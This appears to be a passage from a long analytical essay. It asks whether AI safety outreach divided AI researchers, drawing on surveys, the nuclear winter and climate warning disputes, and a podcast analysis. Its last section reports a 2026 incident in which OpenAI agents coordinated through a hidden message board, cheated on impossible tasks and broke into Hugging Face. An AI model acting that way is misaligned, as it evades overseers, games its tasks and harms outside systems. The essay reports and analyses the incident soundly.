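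Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others exaggerated the risk. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Respondents who wanted AGI soon also agreed more that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, giving the statement an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built.

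These clusters come from correlations between answers, so they show which beliefs go together but not that the respondents form two separate groups. The standard deviations of the answers, which measure their spread, ranged from 1.03 to 1.32. They would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed with each statement and the other half had strongly disagreed. A milder split between agreement and disagreement is still possible.

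The least concerned respondents also knew less about AI safety concepts. Sixty-three per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

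Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. That may be true, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who join a safety fellowship learn its vocabulary. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at only 0.23 with rejecting the view that risks are overstated. Respondents could also accept the idea without knowing the term, since 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

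After the reading, respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant. Field thinks the similar responses to very different texts are evidence of robust worldviews, and that some people may have been defensive. The experiment was too small to support these interpretations.

Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per reading. With a standard deviation of about 1.2, the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 0.36 points. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference about 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about one point on a five-point scale. For the study to reliably detect its effect, a text that takes less than five minutes to read would have to move the average respondent from "neutral" to "agree". This rough calculation ignores the gain from measuring the same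 people before and after. If their two answers correlated at 0.8, the experiment could have detected a difference of about 0.6 points, which is still large for a short excerpt.

Field would have needed about 360 people per reading to detect a quarter-point difference by the simple method. At his completion rate, he would have had to email about 18,000 people.

The experiment is evidence against a large backfire among the people who finished it, but it can't rule out a small backfire or a small success. Some people could also have become more worried and others less so, with the changes partly canceling out in the average. The 24 people who left before the final part may have included the most irritated, and about 90% of those Field emailed never responded.

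Field also asked what respondents found implausible or problematic about the texts. In one of the answers he published, the respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events" and a lack of evidence. In two others, respondents objected to extending a trend on a graph far into the future, and in another, to restrictions on AI development. Field selected these answers, so they don't show how common each complaint was. But in most of them the respondent criticized the argument, and anger at a bad argument is different from reactance.

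### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports larger changes in a very different audience. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments. The audience also asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

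The median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments became more worried, and none became less worried. None of the 10 who described their exposure as "expert level" became more worried, and 2 became less worried.

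That difference doesn't establish a backfire among experts, because two people are far too few. The "experts" had rated their own familiarity with arguments about AI risk and were not necessarily AI researchers. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any field. People who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again, so they would probably move less even if nobody was being defensive.

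The audience was self-selected, the study had no comparison group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to Soares. He and Kestin also wrote the study. It shows that a receptive audience can be more concerned after a talk, but it provides little evidence about sceptical researchers who would never have attended.

People's confidence in their own estimates also rose, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. If a debate has the same effect on sceptics, they could leave more certain that the risk is low without having lowered their estimates. An advocate might then describe them as hardened, although a survey that measured only their probability estimates would show no change.

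### Which explanation fits which complaint

Reactance best fits complaints about how outreach is done, especially when an advocate tells researchers to change jobs or stop their work. It fits less well when the advocate insults them. When an effective altruist called the Mechanize co-founder a traitor, the co-founder had an obvious reason to be angry that had nothing to do with freedom of choice. Researchers who find a text vague or speculative may also be irritated simply because they think it is bad.

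Hardened belief is easier to explain by differences in what researchers already think and whom they trust. Conversations with like-minded colleagues could then maintain those differences. Backfire is the weakest explanation, since experiments seldom produce it. Identity-protective cognition may play some part, but Druckman and McGrath's objection applies here too, because a researcher who ignores an advocate out of loyalty may give the same answers as one who does so out of reasonable distrust.

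These explanations suggest different remedies. If researchers mainly resent pressure, a gentler request should help. If they distrust the source, the same argument might be more persuasive if it came from a machine learning researcher they respect or included an experiment they could repeat. Gentler wording would do little to persuade someone who thinks the evidence is poor.

Resentment could still lead to disbelief over time. Reynolds-Tylus notes that people who experience reactance may disparage the source of a message. A researcher who decides that an advocate is a crank may then discount that advocate's later evidence, like the researcher in the example who distrusted the AI company. Byrnes feared something similar among capabilities researchers. Testing this would require following the same researchers for months after a forceful or a gentle approach, and measuring both their trust in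 the advocate and their response to new evidence.

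## Backlash among experts over nuclear winter and climate warnings

Two earlier disputes show more directly than most psychological experiments how scientists react when someone warns of catastrophe in their own field. In the 1980s Carl Sagan and his colleagues warned that a nuclear war could darken and freeze much of the planet. In 2017 climate scientists criticised a magazine article about the worst possible effects of global warming. In both cases some experts thought the warnings went beyond the evidence. People can lose their colleagues' respect over a warning that turns out to be right, so it helps to compare the complaints with later research.

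### The campaign for nuclear winter

*Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988) traces the idea to the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks. In 1982 they were calculating how a nuclear war would affect the ozone layer when they thought of the smoke from all the fires. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then worked out how the smoke would affect temperatures. Their paper, also titled *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983 and is known as TTAPS, after the initials of their surnames.

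In their account, soot from burning cities would absorb sunlight and heat the surrounding air, which would carry the soot higher, a process called self-lofting. If it reached the stratosphere, above the clouds that produce rain, it could stay there for months and spread around the world. The ground would receive little sunlight but keep losing heat to space. They calculated that many wars involving several thousand megatons of explosives could reduce light to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C.

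The public heard about nuclear winter almost eight weeks before the paper came out. On 30 October, Sagan, an astronomer famous for the television series *Cosmos*, described it in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement that reached more than 10 million Americans. His article, *Nuclear Winter* (1983), also argued that there were far more nuclear weapons than any plausible deterrence required, so readers met a new hypothesis and a case for disarmament together. At about the same time, he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished his findings were "only a ghost story", according to Fellman, in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. The campaign had hired a public relations agency in April, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a hostile account.

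Sagan's co-authors had a practical reason to want a famous ally. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* reports that three of them worked at a NASA research centre whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration, and that Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections.

In Foreign Affairs, Sagan (1983) accepted that apocalyptic predictions have to meet a higher standard of evidence than other claims. But nobody could test the nuclear winter prediction by experiment, "or at least, not more than once", as he said in October 1983 in remarks quoted by The World (2016). He acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have made a serious mistake, but said he wouldn't want to bet his life on it.

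### What other scientists objected to

Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the harshest criticism in Nature. Emanuel (1986) wrote in *Nuclear winter* that research on the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". He complained that the researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about the fires and their smoke, that their models of the atmosphere were very approximate, and that results had appeared in the popular press before peer review.

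Only the last complaint is about outreach, since the first two would have been just as strong if Sagan had never written for *Parade*. Emanuel was also introducing a new study that he welcomed, in which B. W. Golding and colleagues simulated the first hours of a smoke plume. They found that the plume could rise fast enough for water to condense in it, so rain might wash out much of the soot before it spread. Scientists were working on the weak points of TTAPS, in *Nature* and elsewhere, while they argued about its publicity.

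Emanuel's column is probably the best evidence of backlash in this dispute, because he cited the publicity and did not habitually dismiss environmental dangers. He later became well known for research suggesting that global warming makes hurricanes more destructive. But his column doesn't show that the publicity made him think nuclear winter was less likely, and he wanted better research on it.

Defenders of the research answered the complaint about peer review. A letter in the Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists on nuclear winter* pointed out that an international scientific committee had extensively reviewed its own report at a 1985 workshop that included scientists from American nuclear weapons laboratories. The report's findings on physical effects largely agreed with those of the US National Academy of Sciences. This was a good answer about the state of the research in 1986, but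 it didn't change the order in which Sagan had announced his results in 1983.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not directly deny that a nuclear war might cool the climate, but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know. He already supported a missile defence programme and wanted the United States to be able to fight a nuclear war, and nuclear winter threatened the case for both. There would be little point in launching even a successful first strike if it could freeze the attacker's own crops.

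Martin found that people on both sides had held similar views before the nuclear winter debate. John Maddox, the editor of Nature, and some of the other sceptics had long criticised predictions of environmental doom. Paul Ehrlich, who led a companion paper to TTAPS on the biological effects, had been warning of ecological disaster for years. Since their positions on nuclear winter were predictable from their earlier writing, Sagan's publicity can't explain most of the division.

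Martin also thought the proponents had chosen assumptions that favoured the worst case. One TTAPS scenario used only 100 megatons, about 1% of the world's arsenal, and still produced a nuclear winter. Readers often took this to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities, but the scenario involved 1,000 bombs and a huge number of burning cities. Ehrlich and his co-authors raised the possibility of human extinction in their summary and conclusion but did not discuss it in the body of the paper or explain how everyone could die. Martin suggested that people might survive in Tasmania, a southern-hemisphere island with hydroelectric power and many sheep.

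He traced much of the quarrel to a disagreement about what the researchers had to prove. Sagan's side thought it was enough to show that the worst case might happen, because governments ought to know about it. The critics wanted the proponents to identify the most likely outcome and establish it with a high degree of certainty. A critic could therefore accept every calculation in TTAPS and still object to it.

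### From winter to autumn

Some of the most effective criticism came from scientists who took the danger seriously. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had worked on nuclear winter from early on. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, June 1986) presented a milder picture, and they came to think "nuclear autumn" described the likely effects better. TTAPS had used a one-dimensional model, which represented the atmosphere as a single column of air and treated land and sea separately. Three-dimensional models could include winds that carried warmth from the oceans to the land.

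Opponents could quote "nuclear autumn" as a retraction, even though cooling much milder than a nuclear winter can still ruin a harvest. Martin notes that Thompson and Schneider resisted this interpretation of the phrase.

In January 1990, Turco, Toon and colleagues in the original group published a reassessment. *Climate and Smoke* reported that, for the most likely amounts of soot from a full-scale war, three-dimensional models gave average summer cooling of 10 to 20 °C over land in the northern mid-latitudes, compared with the group's original projection of 10 to 25 °C. Estimates of the lumber available to burn had fallen to between a half and a third of the earliest figures, while the group's estimate of the soot from each tonne of fuel had risen about fivefold. The group argued that such changes had largely offset one another. A critic might answer that the old and new results therefore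 agreed partly by luck.

### The Kuwait oil fires

Sagan made a testable forecast in January 1991, during the Gulf War. He said on ABC's *Nightline* that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells would probably have effects very similar to those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer" in 1816. Discover (1992) quoted him as saying that crop failures and starvation seemed "to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

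*Consequences of Kuwait's Fires*, from the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute, reports that many meteorologists considered the gloomiest predictions close to preposterous, and compares the fires' effect on the atmosphere to spraying a fire hose into Niagara Falls. The meteorologists were right about the global climate. The atmospheric scientist Peter Hobbs concluded that the smoke had neither warmed nor cooled the globe, the Dallas Morning News reported in *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992). The smoke rose three or four miles, and would have had to reach seven or eight to cause a nuclear winter. India's monsoon did not fail. The effects were severe only near the fires, and Bahrain, 150 miles away, had its coldest May on record.

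British and German teams had predicted something close to this, so not every climate modeller would have made Sagan's mistake. Turco partly blamed television, telling Discover that on such programmes "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a scientist gets saddled with one prediction. That may explain why Sagan sounded so certain, but his forecast would still have been wrong if he had explained it more fully.

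The fires produced less than 1% of the smoke expected from a full-scale nuclear war, so they were a poor test of nuclear winter as a whole, though a better test of some of its assumptions. The smoke was only about half as dark as researchers had expected, so it absorbed less sunlight and rose less when the sun heated it. The particles also mixed with water, whereas laboratory tests had suggested that fresh soot repels it. Partly because of those tests, Turco and colleagues had lowered their estimate of how much soot would immediately wash out in rain in their 1990 reassessment, though they noted that soot from crude oil might behave differently.

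Fred Singer, a physicist who debated Sagan on *Nightline*, later called nuclear winter "politics disguised as science" in an account published by the Independent Institute. He had reason to feel vindicated about the oil fires in Kuwait. But burning oil wells are a poor guide to the effects of a war that burns hundreds of cities, which would depend on how much soot the city fires sent into the stratosphere.

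### What later models found

Atmospheric scientists returned to the subject in 2007, using modern climate models to simulate smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that most of the new studies predicted global effects even from these smaller wars, but that a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory found negligible effects. Some researchers calculated that a war between the United States and Russia with today's smaller arsenals would cause at least as much cooling as in the coldest part of the last ice age.

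The studies largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the world substantially, but they disagree about how much would get there. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986) concluded that published estimates allowed either minor or massive effects on climate. The range can be this wide because the estimates come from multiplying several uncertain quantities. Suppose the soot in the stratosphere depends on four of them: how much fuel burns, how much soot each tonne produces, what fraction of the soot rises high enough, and what fraction of that isn't washed out by rain. If each could be half or double the best estimate, the result could be anywhere from a sixteenth to sixteen times the central figure.

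The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes in more detail how uncertainty accumulates at each step from the detonations to the effects on society. The committee noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than countries now have. It called for groups of modellers to run the same cases and compare their results.

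According to Ross, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while researchers at the weapons laboratories have generally doubted them. Ross, a critic of those laboratories, thinks institutional interests explain much of this division. But people who want disarmament may also be drawn to research that supports it, and a laboratory's interest in nuclear weapons doesn't make its fire simulations wrong.

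Sagan's record is mixed. He was wrong about Kuwait, and later researchers discounted or qualified the sharp threshold he had used to argue for how far countries should cut their arsenals. But his central claim, that a large nuclear war could cause dangerous cooling far from the fighting, has been neither proved nor refuted. Sagan's manner in 1983, which some scientists disliked, was not evidence about whether soot would rise high enough to cause that cooling.

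How much the dispute damaged the cause is also unclear. Scouras and colleagues attribute the loss of interest in nuclear winter mainly to the end of the Cold War, and list the mixing of science with politics among several lesser reasons. Organised opposition outlasted the dispute. According to Smithsonian magazine, a group of physicists and astronomers who supported missile defence founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984. The institute pressed news organisations to balance critical coverage of the missile defence programme, and later used the same tactics against climate science.

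### The dispute over "The Uninhabitable Earth"

In July 2017, *New York* magazine published *The Uninhabitable Earth*, in which the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the deadly heat, famine, economic collapse and war that could follow if the world failed to cut its emissions. He wrote that he was presenting worst cases rather than the most likely future. More than a dozen scientists reviewed the article for Climate Feedback, a website where researchers check press coverage of climate change, and rated its credibility as low. They found many of its explanations correct but thought it misrepresented some research and left readers with an exaggerated conclusion.

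Michael Mann, a climate scientist known for reconstructing the temperatures of the past thousand years, had two main factual objections. He thought Wallace-Wells overstated the near-term danger from methane in thawing permafrost. He also disputed a claim that satellite data showed the world warming more than twice as fast as scientists had thought, and the magazine corrected it. Mann and two co-authors then argued in the Washington Post that doomsday scenarios were as harmful as denying climate change, because people who think disaster is inevitable see no point in acting.

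Wallace-Wells replied that most people underestimated the danger and that few had heard how bad the less likely outcomes could be. The magazine also published an annotated version with his sources. As with nuclear winter, critics judged the work as a forecast, while its defenders treated it as a description of what might happen.

Mann had spent years defending climate science against people who denied climate change, and nothing in his response suggests that the article made him less worried about it. He objected to the article's errors and to the effect he expected it to have on the public.

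### Does fear put the public off?

Mann's prediction is about how the public responds, which researchers have tested more often than how experts respond to one another. *"Fear Won't Do It"* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) reports studies of how people in Britain responded to images of climate change. Frightening images attracted attention and made the issue seem important, but also tended to make people feel that it was remote or that they could do little about it. Images that people could connect with their daily lives engaged them better. The studies were small, and they measured how people felt more than what they later did.

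A much larger experiment found that the effect depends on what people are asked to do. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A gloomy message about the consequences of climate change raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any of the others. But when participants could do a tedious on-screen task to fund the planting of real trees, none of the eleven increased the number of trees planted, and the gloomy message reduced it.

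Neither the increase in sharing nor the drop in planting shows that the message weakened people's belief. Doing a few minutes of dull work is also very different from deciding which research to pursue, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI researcher would respond to a warning.

Advocacy seems to hurt scientists' credibility with the public less than many of them fear. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher et al., 2017) describes an experiment in which 1,235 Americans saw a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. Depending on the version, the post only described a research finding, made a general call for action, or endorsed a particular policy. The scientist was about equally credible in every version except the one that recommended building more nuclear power plants. The specific policy apparently mattered more than advocacy itself.

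Scientists may judge a colleague more strictly than the public does. Sagan was popular with television audiences, but some scientists resented him for using his fame. Wallace-Wells's article drew an enormous readership but a low rating from scientists. Public enthusiasm for a warning is therefore a poor predictor of how experts will receive it.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Scientists who avoid sounding alarmist can mislead people too. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists have tended to understate climate change, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, so they demand more evidence for dramatic claims, and accusations of alarmism make them more cautious still. According to Smithsonian magazine, Mann similarly wrote that attacks on climate scientists had led them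 to emphasise best-case scenarios.

Sea level is one of their main examples. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out any future acceleration in ice sheet flow because scientists could not yet model it well. The panel disclosed this omission in the report, but many readers remembered only the range.

A strict standard of evidence can make an estimate too low without any dishonesty. Suppose ten processes each have a 60% chance of being real, and each would add 5 centimetres to sea level if it were. A panel that includes only processes it is at least 90% sure of would add nothing to its estimate, although the expected addition is 30 centimetres. The total would be biased downward even though each decision to wait for more evidence looks responsible.

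Brysse and colleagues chose particular cases, and the tendency doesn't affect every prediction. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 old projections of average global temperature with observations. They found that 14 were consistent once they allowed for differences between projected and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. So the bias may be strongest where the science is least settled and the possible outcome most dramatic.

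If AI researchers behave the same way, some who worry about catastrophe will understate their concern to avoid ridicule, as Stuart Russell believed his senior colleagues were doing in 2015. But advocates can also use the argument from least drama to excuse any exaggeration, by claiming that cautious experts are hiding something. Climate researchers could check for the bias by comparing old projections with later measurements, but AI researchers have no past outcomes to compare with predictions of extinction.

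### How far the comparison goes

Like nuclear winter, an AI catastrophe has never happened and cannot be safely tested, and the argument for it has many steps. In both cases, small disagreements about each step can produce an enormous disagreement about the result, and critics accept the early steps more readily than the last one. For example, Martin asked how a nuclear winter would kill everyone in Tasmania, and Gary Marcus asked how a hostile machine would kill every human.

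The physics of nuclear winter is better understood than the risks from AI. Researchers can burn plastic in a laboratory, measure the soot and enter the result into a model of the atmosphere. They have no comparable model of how an AI system much more capable than people would behave, so estimates of AI risk depend more on judgement.

Climate warnings rested on measured trends in carbon dioxide and temperature, a physical explanation linking the two, and broad agreement among climate scientists. Mann and the Climate Feedback reviewers could therefore criticise an article as exaggerated without being mistaken for deniers. For AI risk, researchers have measured rapid growth in what AI systems can do, but this doesn't measure harm, and they disagree about how capability might lead to extinction. Their estimates of the risk vary so widely that a researcher who calls a warning exaggerated could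 hold almost any view of the danger.

People's jobs also seem to affect their views differently in the two fields. Scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories have mostly doubted nuclear winter, as one would expect if people resist the idea that their own work endangers everyone. But at Anthropic, one researcher reported that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Some of them joined the company because they were worried, whereas Teller's colleagues had no such reason to join a weapons laboratory. An employer's interests are therefore a less reliable guide to what an AI researcher will say about catastrophe than to what a weapons scientist will say.

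## Whether outreach caused the split

Some critics of the AI safety community, and some of its members, think its outreach split AI researchers because advocates were alarmist, pushy or insulting. They think a better approach would have avoided much of the damage. In the nuclear winter debate, by contrast, Carl Sagan's publicity annoyed some atmospheric scientists, but most participants had taken sides for reasons that predated it.

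### An argument with four premises

Their argument needs four premises:

1. Hostility or division among AI researchers grew.
2. It grew in response to outreach.
3. A different manner of outreach would have produced less of it.
4. The allies lost in this way mattered more than the people won over.

Each premise depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives the first a probability of 80%, and each of the other three 60% if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a probability of about 17%. But advocates could have reason to change their approach without accepting all four. If a gentler approach would have persuaded as many people and made fewer enemies, it would have been better even if the outreach did more good than harm.

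Public opposition grew. In 2016 a sceptic might write a magazine article, and by 2024 hundreds of people were signing letters against a safety bill. But in 2016 there was no such bill to oppose, and the field was much smaller. If 1% of researchers publicly mock talk of extinction, their number rises from 100 to 500 when the field grows from 10,000 to 50,000, even if no one becomes more hostile. Surveys don't show the field separating into two camps, and none has measured dislike, so nobody knows whether researchers in general became more hostile.

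The best evidence that outreach caused the split comes from people who said so. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors were answering the pause letter, and some opponents of SB 1047 complained about "doomsayers". But several researchers had dismissed the danger before there was much outreach, and many others had not come across the outreach. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, only 39% of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in early 2022 had heard of AI alignment. The interviewees still raised the usual objections, such as that tests would catch a badly behaved system. Some may have been reacting to Elon Musk or to films, but most can't have been reacting to advocates' arguments about alignment.

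It is harder to say whether a different manner of outreach would have helped. Marius Hobbhahn got a better response when he stopped trying to convert people, and forceful language tends to make people resist persuasion. But Pat Hayes called the idea ludicrous in reply to a polite email. Safety research has also moved towards the experiments that sceptics asked for. Silva found that "agent foundations", the field's most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of these papers went from roughly six to eight, so experimental work outgrew the theory without replacing it. Organised opposition increased during the same period, though it might have increased more if safety research had stayed mostly theoretical.

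Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, which worried newcomers more than self-described experts, is the closest thing to a test of a blunt message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that familiarity with the arguments made little difference to people's estimates of the risk before the talk. Afterwards, people who knew the arguments better tended to give lower estimates (correlation −0.25). Soares and Greg Kestin suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. Bluntness might instead have impressed newcomers and irritated experts, but nobody at Harvard heard a gentler version of the talk, so the results can't show what difference the manner made.

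Even if outreach drove away some of the AI safety community's allies, it may have won over more. Average concern among researchers rose modestly up to the end of 2024, and several people from the leading laboratories now publicly agree with the warnings. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, as saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. But Turner's job at DeepMind was to think about how to prevent this, so he may not have needed persuading.

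Whether the gains from outreach outweigh the losses also depends on how much influence each person has. Suppose outreach wins over 100 doctoral students and alienates five eminent professors. If each professor has ten times as much influence as a student, the net gain is equivalent to 50 students. If each has thirty times as much, the net loss is the same size. Students also become senior. Hobbhahn was a student when he had most of his conversations about AI safety, and he now runs Apollo Research, an AI safety company. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers with at most five years' experience were more concerned than their seniors, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. The balance will improve for the advocates if these researchers keep that concern as they gain influence, but not if experience makes them sceptical.

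### Rival explanations

Researchers could also be divided for reasons that have little to do with outreach. For each explanation, the table lists a prediction and a result that would count against the explanation.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach | Researchers whom advocates press become more hostile than similar researchers whom nobody contacts | Both groups change by the same amount |
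| Real disagreement about where current methods lead | Well-informed people who trust one another still disagree about forecasts and mechanisms | The disagreement disappears once both sides are calm and well informed |
| Unfamiliarity with the arguments | Researchers who study the arguments become more worried, even if they had no prior interest | Researchers assigned to study them don't change their minds |
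| Career and financial interest | People's views change after they change employers or sell their shares | People keep their views when their interests change |
| Politics and older quarrels | Earlier allegiances predict views on AI risk better than technical beliefs do | People with the same technical beliefs agree whatever their allegiances |
| Media selection | People quoted in the press have more extreme views than researchers chosen at random | Random samples are as divided as the press suggests |
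| Events | Opinion changes soon after an event, even among people no advocate has reached | Opinion stays the same after major events |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Unlike the others, media selection would explain why the field looks more divided than it is.

### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides the most systematic evidence of real disagreement. It analysed nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The interviews often last two or three hours, so guests have time to explain their reasons.

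Two language models independently broke down each guest's views on AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared both versions with the source and wrote a final one. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and added premises that the guest seemed to take for granted. This produced 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and looked for conflicting premises. They counted a conflict as a "root" if it didn't depend on a deeper one.

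Causal claims made up 28.6% of the premises but 40.1% of the root conflicts, and forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.7% of the root conflicts. Current facts and value judgements were less common among the root conflicts than among the premises (19.0% versus 38.6% for current facts, and 11.1% versus 16.6% for value judgements). For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

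The method can also detect disputes about values. When guests discussed whether AI companions are good for human relationships, value judgements accounted for a larger share of the conflicts, though Koçak and colleagues had too few conclusions on that subject to rule out chance.

These results support the view that the two sides really expect different things from AI, but the results have limits. Fridman chose his guests, and many were not AI researchers. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning, but that check did not cover how the models classified conflicts. Most importantly, people's stated reasons may not reveal resentment. A guest who came to distrust the AI safety community after a rude message would probably still give technical reasons on a podcast. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and they warn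 that disputes about forecasts could turn into conflicts of identity. If outreach contributes to that shift, their data may not show it.

They also cite an adversarial collaboration in which experts with opposing views of AI risk worked together for months. The participants converged very little, and they again disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about morals. By the end they knew each other's arguments well, which counts against unfamiliarity as the main explanation, at least for experts willing to take part.

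Arvind Narayanan's views also suggest that answering researchers' objections to outreach might not have persuaded them of the claim itself. He stopped believing that warnings about extinction distract from present harms, but continued to reject the picture of AI behind them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

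### How far the other explanations go

Unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. Severin Field found that the least concerned experts knew less about AI safety, and *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that researchers who had thought more about machines smarter than people gave more weight to the risk. But in both cases the worry may have come first, and the analysis notes that it is not a controlled study.

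The same analysis gives mixed results on financial interest. Academics were significantly more concerned than people in industry when AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment in general. When the question specified that humans would be unable to control AI, people in industry were significantly more concerned. If financial interest alone determined the answers, people in industry should have been less concerned both times.

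Self-interest can't easily explain some of the warnings from AI companies either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as writing that a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act". But when Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, LeCun accused it of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Self-interest can be used to explain both dismissing the danger and exaggerating it, so it doesn't predict either. Tracking whether people's views change when they change jobs would be a better test of its influence.

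Older divisions between fields explain more of the quarrel with AI ethics researchers than outreach does. Ethics researchers had complained about attention to future AI since at least 2016, and they often study different problems from machine learning researchers and publish in different places. Silva reports that almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, whereas those at two specialist ethics conferences cover governance, participation and accountability. An engineer could therefore attend machine learning conferences for years and seldom meet researchers who consider concern about extinction a distraction.

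Journalists probably make the field look more extreme than it is. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* contrasts the image of computer scientists fixated on existential risk with the survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, few of whom named it as their main concern. Selective quotation can also make one person sound more alarmed than they are. In his September 2026 warning, Evan Hubinger said the risk from present models was low, but The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported only his estimate of the chance of extinction.

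### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Events can change opinion without help from advocates, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 did not change the median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the warnings more directly, because it involved AI systems doing something their developers had not intended.

According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were not supposed to communicate did so through a hidden message board. Some had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. 700 took part in the attack. Hobbhahn called the incident "clear evidence that the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely".

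Some people who were already worried became more worried. Ajeya Cotra, whose essay on alignment had been unpopular with the researchers Gates surveyed, helped investigate the incident. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists five things she had been very wrong about, such as her assumption that either a few agents had broken out separately or one agent had started several others.

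In *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Barry (2026) was less surprised by what the agents could do, because expert assessments and hacking tests had already suggested that leading models were capable of such an attack. A researcher could therefore have learned little from the incident about AI's abilities, but a good deal about how AI might use them.

Critics of the warnings drew other lessons from the incident. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, where she works, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf called the story of machines going rogue a distraction. She blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident, and said talk of autonomy helped the company avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* notes that OpenAI had told the model under test to look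 for advanced ways to break into systems. Security experts interviewed for Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* wanted tighter oversight rather than panic.

Hobbhahn and Khlaaf broadly agree about what the agents did, but disagree about whether the main cause was the nature of the agents or OpenAI's carelessness. They therefore also disagree about whether better engineering would be enough. In June 2026, LeCun said he did not expect generally reliable agents until developers base them on "world models", which represent how the world works (eWeek's *LeCun Calls Musk’s xAI a ‘Failure’, Warns of AI Bubble Burst*). The incident is consistent with his view, because agents that break into another company to cheat on a test are not reliable, though they can still be dangerous.

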